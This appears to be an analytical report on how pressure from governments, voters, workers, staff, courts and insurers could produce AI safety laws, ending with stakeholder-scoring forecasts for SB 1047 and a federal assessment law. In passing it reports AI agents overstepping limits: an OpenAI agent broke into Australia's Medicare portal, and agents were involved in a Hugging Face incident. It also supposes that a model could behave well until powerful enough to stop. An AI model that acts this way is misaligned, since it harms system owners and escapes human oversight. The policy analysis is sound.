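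A government can use procurement to set conditions on the AI it buys for itself without passing a new law. A health ministry, for example, can refuse to buy any model that an independent body has not assessed, and can make incident reporting a condition of the contract. This works fastest where the government is a large customer. It does not cover private buyers, and a developer can sell the ministry an assessed model while selling everyone else a newer, unassessed one.

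Joint testing helps with the shortage of experts. Australia, Britain and the EU belong to a network of public testing bodies, formed in 2024, whose members have run tests together. A state with few specialists could contribute tests in its own language or on its own power grid and rely on Britain for the hardest cyber work. Britain's partners would then also depend on the access that developers voluntarily give Britain.

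None of these measures would have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal. It attacked over the internet from a foreign company's systems, and could have done so even if OpenAI had never had an Australian customer. Market access gives a government influence over a developer only while the developer wants to sell in that country. For protection from developers that don't want to sell in Australia, the country depends on the governments where they are based, and therefore on some kind of international agreement.

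### Why a treaty needs several willing governments at once

Some forms of cooperation can begin with whichever countries are willing. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed up and the EU supports it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Such a body could collect incident reports and publish warnings without American or Chinese help, though it would have less information. The British committee wants a convention on AI safety in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies.

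A treaty that slowed development or required assessment everywhere would be different, because the United States and China, like two rival developers, may each be willing to be bound only if the other is too. The governments keenest on a treaty have few frontier developers to bind, and Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax".

Willingness also comes and goes. Suppose a treaty needs three governments, and each is willing in any given year with a probability of 0.5, independently of the others and of earlier years. The chance that all three are willing in the same year is 0.5³, or 0.125. Over four years, the chance that this happens at least once is:

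1 − (1 − 0.125)⁴ ≈ 0.41

The governments can improve these odds with a treaty that each may ratify when it is willing, but that binds nobody until all three have ratified. Each then has a chance of 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94, of ratifying within the four years, and the chance that all three do so is:

(1 − 0.5⁴)³ ≈ 0.82

The Montreal Protocol on ozone had a clause of this type. The protocol took effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Such a clause suits governments that are willing to act only if others do, because none of them has to give anything up first.

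The calculation assumes that no government withdraws its ratification while waiting for the others, and that each government's willingness is independent of the others'. But a trade war could make both the United States and China unwilling, and a serious accident could make both willing for a few months. If diplomats had already drafted a treaty, the two governments could use those months to ratify it rather than negotiate one.

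## Voters, workers, staff and courts as sources of pressure

Voters, juries, workers, company staff and insurers can change what a legislator or chief executive stands to gain or lose, and so make someone with more capacity than they have more willing to act. Voters cannot draft an assessment law themselves, for example, and a jury cannot set up a testing office.

| Source of pressure | Incentive it supplies | Whom it moves | An example |
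|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Winning or losing elections | Legislators and governors | The governor of Texas halted permits for data centres before the 2026 election |
| Workers | Strikes and organised votes | Employers and political parties | Hollywood writers won limits on AI in scripts in 2023 |
| Company staff | Resignation and disclosure | Executives and boards | OpenAI's board reinstated Sam Altman in 2023 |
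| Courts | Damages and bad publicity | Developers | Character.AI stopped open-ended chats with minors in 2025 |
| Insurers | The price or refusal of cover | Developers and their customers | Insurers wrote AI exclusions into liability policies |

None of these examples produced a rule requiring independent assessment of frontier models. The people applying pressure had other goals, so a forecaster has to ask how much of that pressure would carry over to a safety law.

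### What voters want and what decides their votes

Most people want governments to regulate AI. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. *UK Compass*, which draws on focus groups and a representative survey of 2,774 British adults, found overwhelming support for more active regulation and concluded that views on AI increasingly affected how people vote. Yet Britain has no law on frontier models.

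That gap between public opinion and policy is common. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared what Americans wanted with what their government did on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002. They found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect on policy once they accounted for the preferences of the wealthy and of interest groups. Critics replied that average and wealthy Americans agree on most questions, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. Either way, a large majority in a poll is weak evidence that a law will follow.

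A legislator has more reason to worry about how many people would change their vote over a law than about how many support it in a poll. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district and 80 per cent of them, or 240,000, want an assessment law. If 1 per cent of those supporters would switch from the incumbent to the challenger over it, the incumbent would lose 2,400 votes and the challenger would gain 2,400, shrinking the incumbent's margin by 4,800 votes, or 1.6 percentage points. Only members in very close races would need to care. If support were still 80 per cent but 5 per cent of supporters would switch, the margin would shrink by 8 points, and many more members would have to pay attention.

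Some people respond to their worries about AI by using it less, without involving politicians. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* found in a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults that 42 per cent deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of concerns about privacy and security. This might reduce developers' sales, but it gives ministers no reason to introduce a bill.

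### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures concerning data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Opponents of the data centres won 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The measures were in ten states, with 21 in Ohio. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. In Piqua, Ohio, residents recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed a $1 billion Meta data centre.

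Opponents probably got measures onto the ballot mainly in places where they expected to win, so 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition. But Stanciuc cites a national NBC News exit poll in which 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

Voters may call an issue a major factor without changing their vote because of it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were not the most crucial issue. Most voters who opposed them backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their own party's candidates, so the issue did not outweigh party, at least for those Republicans.

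The evidence from defeated candidates is similarly ambiguous. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) had rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), and reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. How much this shows about voters' views on AI depends on how many of the Republicans in close races were boosters. If 80 per cent were, 12 of the 15 losers would have been boosters even if nobody had voted on AI.

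The best evidence that voters moved an official comes from Texas. On 21 September, six weeks before the election, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data-centre permits. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had blamed him for the pace of construction. Abbott had welcomed the industry and had little reason to stop it then except the coming vote. He still lost the election. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, as PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports.

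*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists these voters' concerns as electricity costs, local control and the speed of building. The voters were not asking for safety tests. The environment matters to them too. *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (PBS News, 2026) describes a poll in which Americans had become more worried over the past year about AI's effects on the environment. In South Carolina, advertisements against "Data Center Darline" Graham, whom AI super PACs supported, accused her of caring more about a data centre than about the cost of living.

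The winners' promises match these concerns. Hinojosa's moratorium would last until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there, wants to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres that is projected to cost $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). A developer could meet all these demands without letting an assessor examine its models.

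Permits could still give a state some bargaining power over safety. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned US capacity, and a state could in principle grant permits only to developers that accept outside assessment. No winning candidate in Texas, Ohio or Georgia appears to have campaigned on such a condition. Companies could also move their projects to other states, and a legislator who has already voted to restrict data centres may feel they have done enough on AI for one term.

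Combining data centres with AI safety might even lose a federal safety bill votes. In Newsweek's ratings, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the parties were close on safety. A bill that needs 60 senators is more likely to get them if it sticks to safety.

### Which harms get people to act?

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, published a randomised trial of how to turn concern about AI into action. The group registered its plan in advance and recruited 3,467 British adults. Its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, says researchers show people different possible harms, such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance or extinction, and compare what they say they would do and whether they take a real step, such as signing a petition.

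The trial scored each harm on an index of willingness to act:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---:|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

These scores rank the harms against one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people would act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were readier to act on harms that were happening now or that threatened others they felt responsible for. By the end of the survey, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is more convincing than a stated intention, but signing a petition takes little effort and the participants had just read about the dangers.

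*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that extinction was the weakest theme, but jobs and children ranked highest, not the environment. Extinction's last place is therefore the more reliable finding, while the best message may depend on the country, the date and the exact wording. The paper suggests that extinction does so badly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and have nobody in particular to protect in a story where everyone dies.

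Extinction is one of the main reasons for wanting an assessment law, but campaigners recruit few people by talking about it. They recruit many more by talking about electricity bills, though these recruits may stop campaigning once they have blocked the local data centre. Harms to children may be a better issue to campaign on, since an independent assessment could test for them directly, but a legislature might respond with a law that covers chatbots and not frontier models.

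### Could job losses unite workers against AI?

Unlike scattered voters, unions can agree on a demand and withhold work until they get it. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. The contract limits how employers use AI but doesn't restrict what developers build. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so a strike strong enough to stop AI development would have to include many workers who aren't members.

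Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred think this could happen. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, they look for a way to get a lasting international ban on advanced AI research, a far more demanding goal than an assessment law. They start from an argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that preventing AI accidents may be counterproductive. Small accidents can serve as warnings, so with fewer of them people may become complacent and never ban the research that leads to a fatal one. On this view, it may be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

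Sterri and Skjelbred find this strategy ethically doubtful, because it makes serious harm more likely for a ban that might never come or might prove unnecessary. They also doubt that it would work. If an accident killed a few people, companies could call it a fixable glitch, and if it nearly killed everyone, it might be too late to respond. There may also be no warning, because a dangerous model could behave well until it was powerful enough that it no longer needed to.

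They propose using job losses instead. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI replaces workers quickly in many occupations, and some of them see no point in retraining for jobs that AI will take next.
2. Mass unemployment makes people angry, and companies cannot dismiss it as a glitch.
3. Unions organise that anger across borders, with support from small businesses and employers that also fear ruin.
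4. Governments agree to freeze AI at a level that no longer threatens jobs, which also happens to protect humanity from more powerful systems.

The first step has to happen quickly. If jobs disappeared gradually, new ones would appear, politicians could make small concessions, and people who lost their jobs might blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, people who want a ban might have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections or a universal basic income.

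Their own ethical objection applies to that suggestion, since it too would allow people to come to harm for an uncertain goal. They concede that the strategy is "at the very least, ethically dubious" but think it less bad than using accidents. Society already lets firms replace workers with machines, provided they give proper notice, because automation tends to make almost everyone richer in the long run. That usual defence of automation covers an employer who automates to cut costs, but it does not obviously cover a campaigner who opposes unemployment support so that people will suffer enough to revolt.

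Mass unemployment could also help authoritarians gain power, raise the risk of war, or increase the number of skilled people angry enough to misuse AI. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that a coalition for slowing automation, which one might favor because of these dangers, is unlikely to form before workers feel threatened. They add that a ban on using AI at work would not stop research, so increasingly capable models would accumulate until the ban collapsed and companies deployed them all at once.

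Another objection is that the backlash would come too late, because developers can build a dangerous model long before ordinary businesses have reorganised around it. Proponents of the backlash argument answer that AI research costs so much that investors will keep paying only if each generation of models earns money, so widespread automation should come before the worst danger. The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents weaken this answer, because both involved agents that OpenAI was testing or using internally, and so a model can do harm before it becomes a product.

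The same incidents suggest that accidents are more useful politically than Sterri and Skjelbred expected. There were warnings, and afterwards OpenAI and the Australian government both moved towards compulsory checks, though not towards a ban. Accidents seem better suited to winning a limited, already drafted rule than a ban, and officials can prepare the draft without anyone causing or permitting an accident.

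Unions are also unlikely to trust allies who worked to speed up layoffs, a practical weakness in the strategy that the paper partly acknowledges. It considers having some people accelerate automation while others build the coalition, but admits that this might fail if the public found out. Campaigners for an assessment law can avoid the problem by openly supporting protections for workers and asking unions to back independent testing in return.

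### Company staff

Frontier developers depend on a small number of researchers whom rivals would hire, and some of those researchers know about dangers that nobody outside has seen. They can pressure executives by threatening to leave, and governments by disclosing these dangers.

Employees' threats to leave can be very effective. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit. He was reinstated within five days. Staff do not always push for more oversight, and in this case they overruled the board that was supposed to provide it. In 2018, by contrast, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google let the contract lapse.

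A few dissenters have far less power. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). On 9 October, after the three had published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, OpenAI defended the decision. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts:

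| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | A "breach of trust"; an investigation found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information | They put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Balesni |
| Contact with outsiders | Gave no details | Korbak was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and says talking to METR was his job |
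| Sensitive material | They mishandled it | Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material |
| Effect on safety | The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" | Messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement |

METR had been investigating the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation. Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher could break a rule about confidential information while doing valuable safety work. In November OpenAI agreed to let METR and three other organisations assess its work, which is evidence against the simplest version of the accusation, that it was punishing researchers merely for contact with METR. But outsiders cannot resolve the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and which policy it broke.

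Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This holds on either account. The remaining staff do not know who is right either. If they suspect that talking to an evaluator could end their careers, they will say less, and the evaluator's report will be less useful. A law requiring independent assessment would therefore need to protect employees who speak to evaluators.

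Twenty House Democrats responded to the dismissals with a letter asking Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight exists, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Signing a letter takes little effort, and twenty members are less than 5 per cent of the House. But the letter linked a staff dispute to a demand for outside checks, which the researchers could not have imposed by themselves.

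California's SB 53, as Newsom signed it, offers the most specific American protection. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal channel. The protection has two important limits:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may have to rely on more general laws.
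- It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power over the matter. A private evaluator such as METR is not on that list.

In the European Union, the general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects people who go to the press, but usually only if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025 to provide federal protection. Such a law would be easier to pass than an assessment requirement because it needs no testing office. It would also make any later assessments more informative.

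### What lawsuits have made companies do

A court can make a developer pay for harm without waiting for a legislature. The leading cases so far have mostly concerned chatbots, copyright and social media:

| Case | In court | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | In May 2025, a federal judge let a mother's product-liability claims proceed after her 14-year-old son's suicide; the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 | Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 |
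| *Raine v. OpenAI* | In August 2025, parents sued over the suicide of their 16-year-old son | OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | In June 2025, a judge ruled that training on books could be fair use but keeping a library of pirated ones was not | Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files |
| Trial of Meta and YouTube | In March 2026, a California jury found them liable for addictive design that harmed a child | The companies contested the verdict |

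Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products before any court ordered them to. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, because regulators and legislators were also taking an interest in children's use of chatbots. Still, the timing suggests that companies respond to the prospect of a trial, which makes internal documents public, as well as to a judgment.

The judge's ruling in *Garcia* matters beyond chatbots for children. She treated Character.AI's app as a product for the purposes of the claims and declined, at that early stage, to hold that its output was protected speech. If other courts follow her, a developer could be liable for releasing a model with a defective design. But the case settled, so no jury decided it and no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

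Liability gives a developer a mixed incentive to invite independent assessors. A good report helps it show that it took reasonable care, but a bad one gives the next plaintiff proof that the company knew about the danger, so a cautious lawyer might advise against commissioning an assessment. A law that made assessment compulsory would prevent developers from avoiding a bad report by not asking for one.

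Courts are also slow and need a plaintiff who has been harmed and can prove the cause. A company that finds an AI agent in its servers could do this. Proof would be much harder if a terrorist had used several models over several months to design a pathogen, and a lawsuit after an attack would do little to make up for the harm.

### Insurers

Insurers could charge developers for the risk of a lawsuit before anything goes wrong. Suppose an insurer estimates that an unassessed developer has a 2 per cent annual chance of a $300 million claim, and that independent assessment would halve that chance. The expected annual loss would fall from $6 million to $3 million, so the insurer could offer a discount of up to $3 million, enough to cover a $2 million assessment.

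So far, insurers have more often responded by refusing cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An insurer that adds the broadest exclusion to a general liability policy will not pay for injury or damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several other types of policy, including those that protect directors.

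The exclusions seem to have changed how developers plan to pay for harm more than how they prevent it. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money for legal claims because they could not buy enough insurance. OpenAI had reportedly arranged cover of up to $300 million, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. A company that bears its own risk still has a reason to be careful, but it has no insurer that might insist on an inspection. Business customers whose own policies exclude AI may take over that role by buying only from developers that can show an independent assessment.

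Insurance also works badly for the largest disasters. If a model caused $50 billion in damage, an insurer with a $300 million limit would pay 0.6 per cent of it, so even a perfectly calculated premium would reflect little of the danger. Because there is no record of such disasters, insurers cannot tell whether an assessment halves the risk or has no effect.

Electrical goods offer a more encouraging precedent. American fire insurers helped fund the testing body that became Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894, because faulty wiring was burning down buildings they had insured. Manufacturers then had a commercial reason to submit their products, and local governments later wrote Underwriters Laboratories' standards into their building codes. Insurers could help pay for AI assessors in the same way, and a few start-ups already sell cover to companies that pass an audit. But fires were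 frequent enough for insurers to learn which tests worked, so insurer-funded testing of AI is more likely to succeed with common failures, such as agents that leak data or break into other companies' systems, than with a catastrophe that has never happened.

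## Combining the judgements: a scoring method and two worked cases

A campaign for an AI safety law faces many actors at once, and a separate judgement about each one does not show whether the law will pass. The simplest way to put the judgements together is a chart. Planners usually credit the power-interest grid to Mendelow, a management scholar. It sorts actors by how much power they have over a decision and how much interest they take in it. A guide to change in social care from the University of Birmingham gives this advice for each cell:

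| | Low interest | High interest |
|---|---|---|
| **High power** | Keep satisfied | Engage closely and influence actively |
| **Low power** | Monitor with minimum effort | Keep informed |

Washington State's *Power & Impact Matrix* (2025) uses a similar grid to choose how to gather information, with interviews for people who care a lot and perhaps a survey for powerful people who don't. It also tells users to update people's positions on the grid as their power and interest change.

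The grid helps campaigners divide their time, but it is not much use for forecasting. It records interest, not support, so a bill's author and its fiercest opponent can be in the same cell. It also has no rule for adding the cells together. The University of Birmingham notes that most of the effort goes to the powerful, and the people most affected by a change may be neglected. For example, patients whose records an AI agent might expose would probably be in the bottom row.

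### The PRINCE method

PRINCE adds a score for which side each actor is on, which the grid lacks. William Coplin and Michael O'Leary, political scientists at Syracuse University, developed it around 1970, at first as a computer simulation. *Development and Presentation of a National War College Elective Course* (Consolidated Analysis Centers Inc., 1971) describes an early version in which a student ran American foreign policy while the computer played the Soviet Union, France, India and Pakistan. *Everyman's Prince* (Coplin, O'Leary and Vasquez, 1972) presented the method to ordinary readers, and *Public policy skills in action* (Coplin, 2017) still gave it a chapter.

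The pencil-and-paper version needs no computer. GovLoop's *How Do You Analyze Stakeholders?* sets out the scales from a 1976 edition of the book:

1. Choose a goal specific enough that you can tell whether you have reached it.
2. List the people and organisations that could affect the result.
3. Score each one's position, from −3 (strong opposition) to +3 (strong support).
4. Score its power over this issue, from 0 (none) to 3 (strong).
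5. Score its priority, which the book calls salience, from 0 (does not care) to 3 (cares a great deal).
6. Multiply the three scores to get the actor's weight.

Forecasters then usually turn the weights into a share:

**share of support = sum of positive weights / sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs**

An actor with moderate support, strong power and low priority scores 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. A campaign group with strong support, weak power and high priority scores 3 × 1 × 3 = 9. A powerful supporter can therefore score lower than a weak one that supports regulation more strongly and gives it higher priority.

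Position is the hardest of the three to score consistently, because people use words like "strong" differently. The 1971 simulation used a longer scale, from −10 to +10, and tied the scores to conduct. An actor near the middle would give only verbal or symbolic support. At higher scores it would help organise the fight, then commit its own resources, and at +10 it would lead. These descriptions are worth using with the shorter scale too.

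A neutral actor scores 0 for position, so it adds nothing to the sum, however powerful it is. Later versions of PRINCE instead give it a weight of power × priority and count half of that weight as support.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop, according to McKay's *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill*. Their developers would have had to adopt a safety and security protocol, be honest with the public about it, and undergo outside audits, but not follow the auditors' recommendations. The state's attorney general could have gone to court to enforce the bill before any harm occurred.

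Suppose a forecaster scored SB 1047 on 27 August 2024, the day before the Assembly voted on it, to estimate how likely it was to become law that year. Every number here is a judgement.

| Actor | Position | Power | Priority | Weight | Reason |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Senator Scott Wiener | +3 | 2 | 3 | +18 | Wrote the bill and negotiated its amendments |
| Senate majority | +2 | 3 | 2 | +12 | Passed an earlier version 32 to 1 |
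| Assembly majority | +2 | 3 | 2 | +12 | Its Appropriations Committee had just let the bill through |
| AI safety groups | +3 | 1 | 3 | +9 | Sponsored the bill but had no votes |
| Anthropic | +1 | 2 | 2 | +4 | Thought the bill probably worth its costs |
| Elon Musk | +2 | 1 | 1 | +2 | Said California should probably pass it |
| Governor Gavin Newsom | −1 | 3 | 2 | −6 | No stated position, but wary of overregulating AI |
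| OpenAI | −2 | 2 | 2 | −8 | Wanted federal rules instead |
| Google and Meta | −2 | 2 | 2 | −8 | Wrote to Wiener with their concerns |
| Democrats on the House Science Committee | −2 | 1 | 2 | −4 | Saw substantial problems even after the amendments |
| US Chamber of Commerce | −3 | 1 | 2 | −6 | Asked for a veto |

A Reuters story carried by ThePrint reported that Meta warned the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, and that OpenAI complained it created an uncertain legal environment. Anthropic is harder to score. It had earlier sent a "Support if Amended" letter. In its second letter, Anthropic (2024) judged the amended bill about halfway between the original and the version it wanted. It thought the burden on companies like itself was probably feasible, but still worried about enforcement before harm had occurred and thought unclear wording could distract auditors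 from the central safety questions. It was "not certain" that the benefits exceeded the costs, and it never asked Newsom to sign. This is weak support, so a score of +1 seems right.

The positive weights add up to 57 and the negative ones to 32, so the share of support is 57/89, or 64 per cent. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, whereas someone who read the share as a probability would have expected it to become law.

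A better score for Newsom would not have fixed this. If the forecaster had known that he was completely opposed and cared about nothing else, and had scored him −3, 3 and 3, his weight would have been −27 and the share would still have been 52 per cent (57/110). PRINCE counts a governor's veto as one weight among many, and on this scale three weak actors equal one strong one. The share also depends on how finely the forecaster divides each side. Listing the AI safety groups as three organisations with 9 points each, instead of as one with 9 points, would raise the original share from 64 to 70 per cent without any change in California.

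### Testing each consent separately

The remedy is to estimate the chance that each veto player in turn will let the bill through, then multiply those chances. SB 1047 had to pass the Assembly, win a Senate vote accepting the Assembly's amendments, and then avoid a veto by the governor. Two-thirds of both chambers could override a veto, but California's legislature had not done so for more than forty years, so a forecaster could ignore that route.

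| Consent needed | Judged chance on 27 August | Reason |
|---|---:|---|
| Assembly passes the bill | 0.90 | Large Democratic majority; some members of Congress lobbying against it |
| Senate accepts the amendments | 0.95 | It had passed a stricter version almost unanimously |
| Governor does not veto it | 0.45 | Wary of the bill, and under pressure from both sides |

The product is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.38, so a bill with 64 per cent of the weighted support had a bit more than one chance in three of becoming law. Nearly all the doubt was about whether one man was willing to sign it, since signing a bill takes almost no capacity.

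This also means that the letter writers get no factor of their own, because they could affect the result only by persuading someone with a vote or a veto. They evidently understood this. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto before the Assembly had voted, arguing that the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal work. Anthropic had written to him the day before. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's Speaker that they had already sent Newsom their objections.

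Both chambers passed the bill by the end of August, so the first two factors became 1 and the forecast rose to 0.45. On 17 September Newsom said publicly that he worried about the bill's chilling effect on the industry. A forecaster might then have cut the figure to 0.3. When Newsom vetoed the bill, his main objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The Chamber's letter had stressed other points, so even a forecaster who predicted the veto might have been wrong about the reason.

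### A federal law with a power to block

The second case is still open. The change is that, by 31 December 2027, Congress passes a law that requires independent assessment of frontier models before release and lets a regulator block a release. The scores below are judgements as of 5 December 2026, based on the evidence about each actor given earlier.

| Actor | Position | Power | Priority | Weight | Reason |
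|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| House Democratic leaders | +2 | 3 | 2 | +12 | Their members wrote strict bills, but no vote is scheduled |
| Senate Democratic leaders | +2 | 3 | 2 | +12 | One of their members wrote the MONITOR Act |
| Republican senators needed for 60 votes | −1 | 3 | 1 | −3 | A few want controls; most have other priorities |
| President Trump | −2 | 3 | 2 | −12 | Accepts voluntary audits; turned down a voluntary 90-day review |
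| OpenAI | +1 | 2 | 2 | +4 | Backs compulsory audits, less clearly a wait before release |
| Anthropic | +1 | 2 | 3 | +6 | Drafted a bill, with a narrow power to block |
| Leading the Future | −2 | 2 | 3 | −12 | Spends heavily on candidates who favour light rules |
| Advocacy coalition | +3 | 1 | 3 | +9 | Wants compulsory independent audits; has no votes |

Anthropic gets only +1, partly because in its 2024 letter on SB 1047 the company asked to narrow enforcement before harm occurs. Blocking a release is a clear case of such enforcement.

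The share of support is 43/70, or 61 per cent, about the same as for SB 1047. The three consents give a very different picture:

| Consent needed | Judged chance | Reason |
|---|---:|---|
| House passes a bill with both parts | 0.5 | Democrats will control the floor; leaders have not yet committed to a text |
| 60 senators agree to end debate on it | 0.2 | Needs Republicans, and the strict bills have attracted only one, in the House |
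| Trump signs it, or Congress overrides him | 0.3 | He has called the warnings about AI exaggerated |

The House's figure of 0.5 is the 0.6 chance that its leaders make a sustained attempt, multiplied by the chance of a little over 0.8 that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying the probabilities of the three consents gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03.

Most of the difficulty comes from the wording of the change. For a law that required regular independent audits but let developers release models without waiting for them, reasonable figures might be 0.6, 0.35 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.105. That is more than three times the chance for the version with the power to block releases. These figures don't settle whether the weaker law is worth having, but campaigners should know roughly how much the power to block lowers their chance of success.

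### Which actor's shift matters most?

A sensitivity check changes one score at a time. In the PRINCE table, moving either Trump or Leading the Future one step towards support raises the share from 61 to 67 per cent. Moving any other actor one step raises it to about 64 per cent, except for the advocacy coalition, which is already at the top of the scale. On this evidence, a campaigner might put as much effort into softening the super PAC network's opposition as into persuading the president, and would give the Republican senators low priority.

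The consents rank the actors differently:

| Change | New chance of the law |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.030 |
| House, from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.036 |
| Trump, from 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.040 |
| Senate, from 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.045 |

As with capacity and willingness, the same improvement helps most where the chance is lowest, which here is the Senate. But an extra 0.1 may also be hardest to achieve in the Senate, so a campaigner has to weigh the benefit against the effort.

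If OpenAI and Anthropic both campaigned for a power to block, and this raised the Senate's figure from 0.2 to 0.25, the chance of the law would rise from 0.030 to 0.0375. That is a small increase for a large change in two companies' positions. It could be bigger if their support also reassured the White House.

### Actors that move together

Changing one score at a time assumes that the other actors don't react, which is least realistic for Trump. If he asked Congress for the law, many Republican senators would follow him. Suppose his figure rose to 0.95 and the Senate's to 0.5. The chance of the law would then be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.24. His shift matters far more than anyone else's once his influence on the Senate is included. But he would probably want something in return, such as a law that overrides the states. If that demand lost enough Democratic votes to cut the House's figure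 to 0.4, the chance would fall to 0.19.

Coplin and O'Leary knew that actors change their positions. In the 1971 simulation, as Consolidated Analysis Centers Inc. explains, the four computer-run countries tried to win one another over, and groups at home changed their views in response to the player's actions. The paper version, as GovLoop describes it, includes a chart that records whether each actor tends to agree or disagree with each of the others. A forecaster can use the chart to judge who would follow if one actor changed sides, and then rescore those actors too.

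Correlation also matters within a chamber. The Center for Evaluation Innovation's *Measuring Political Will* recommends rating every member of a decision-making body separately, on support and on influence. That is better than a single score for "the Senate", but the ratings cannot simply be added up. Suppose 50 senators are certain to vote for a bill and another 20 each have a 0.4 chance of joining them. The expected total is 58 votes. The chance that at least ten of the 20 vote for the bill, bringing it to 60 votes, is about 0.24 if they decide independently and 0.4 if they all follow the same leader.

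Actors who never speak to each other can also move together because they respond to the same events. The PRS Group, which sells forecasts of political risk, has a way to handle this that Coplin and O'Leary also designed. PRS Group's *PRS Methodology* (2014) first names the three governments most likely to be in power in a country and gives each a probability. It then forecasts the risks under each government and weights them by those probabilities. The same approach works for the federal law, with an AI accident in place of a change of government. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance of an accident bad enough to dominate American politics for months:

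| Scenario | Chance | House | Senate | Trump | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious accident | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| No serious accident | 0.8 | 0.425 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.011 |

The odd-looking figures in the second row keep the averages for the House, the Senate and Trump at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. But the chance of the law is now (0.2 × 0.28) + (0.8 × 0.011), or about 0.06, twice the first estimate. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because the three tend to be willing at the same time. Most of the law's chance comes from the scenario with a probability of only 0.2.

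### Hindsight and false precision

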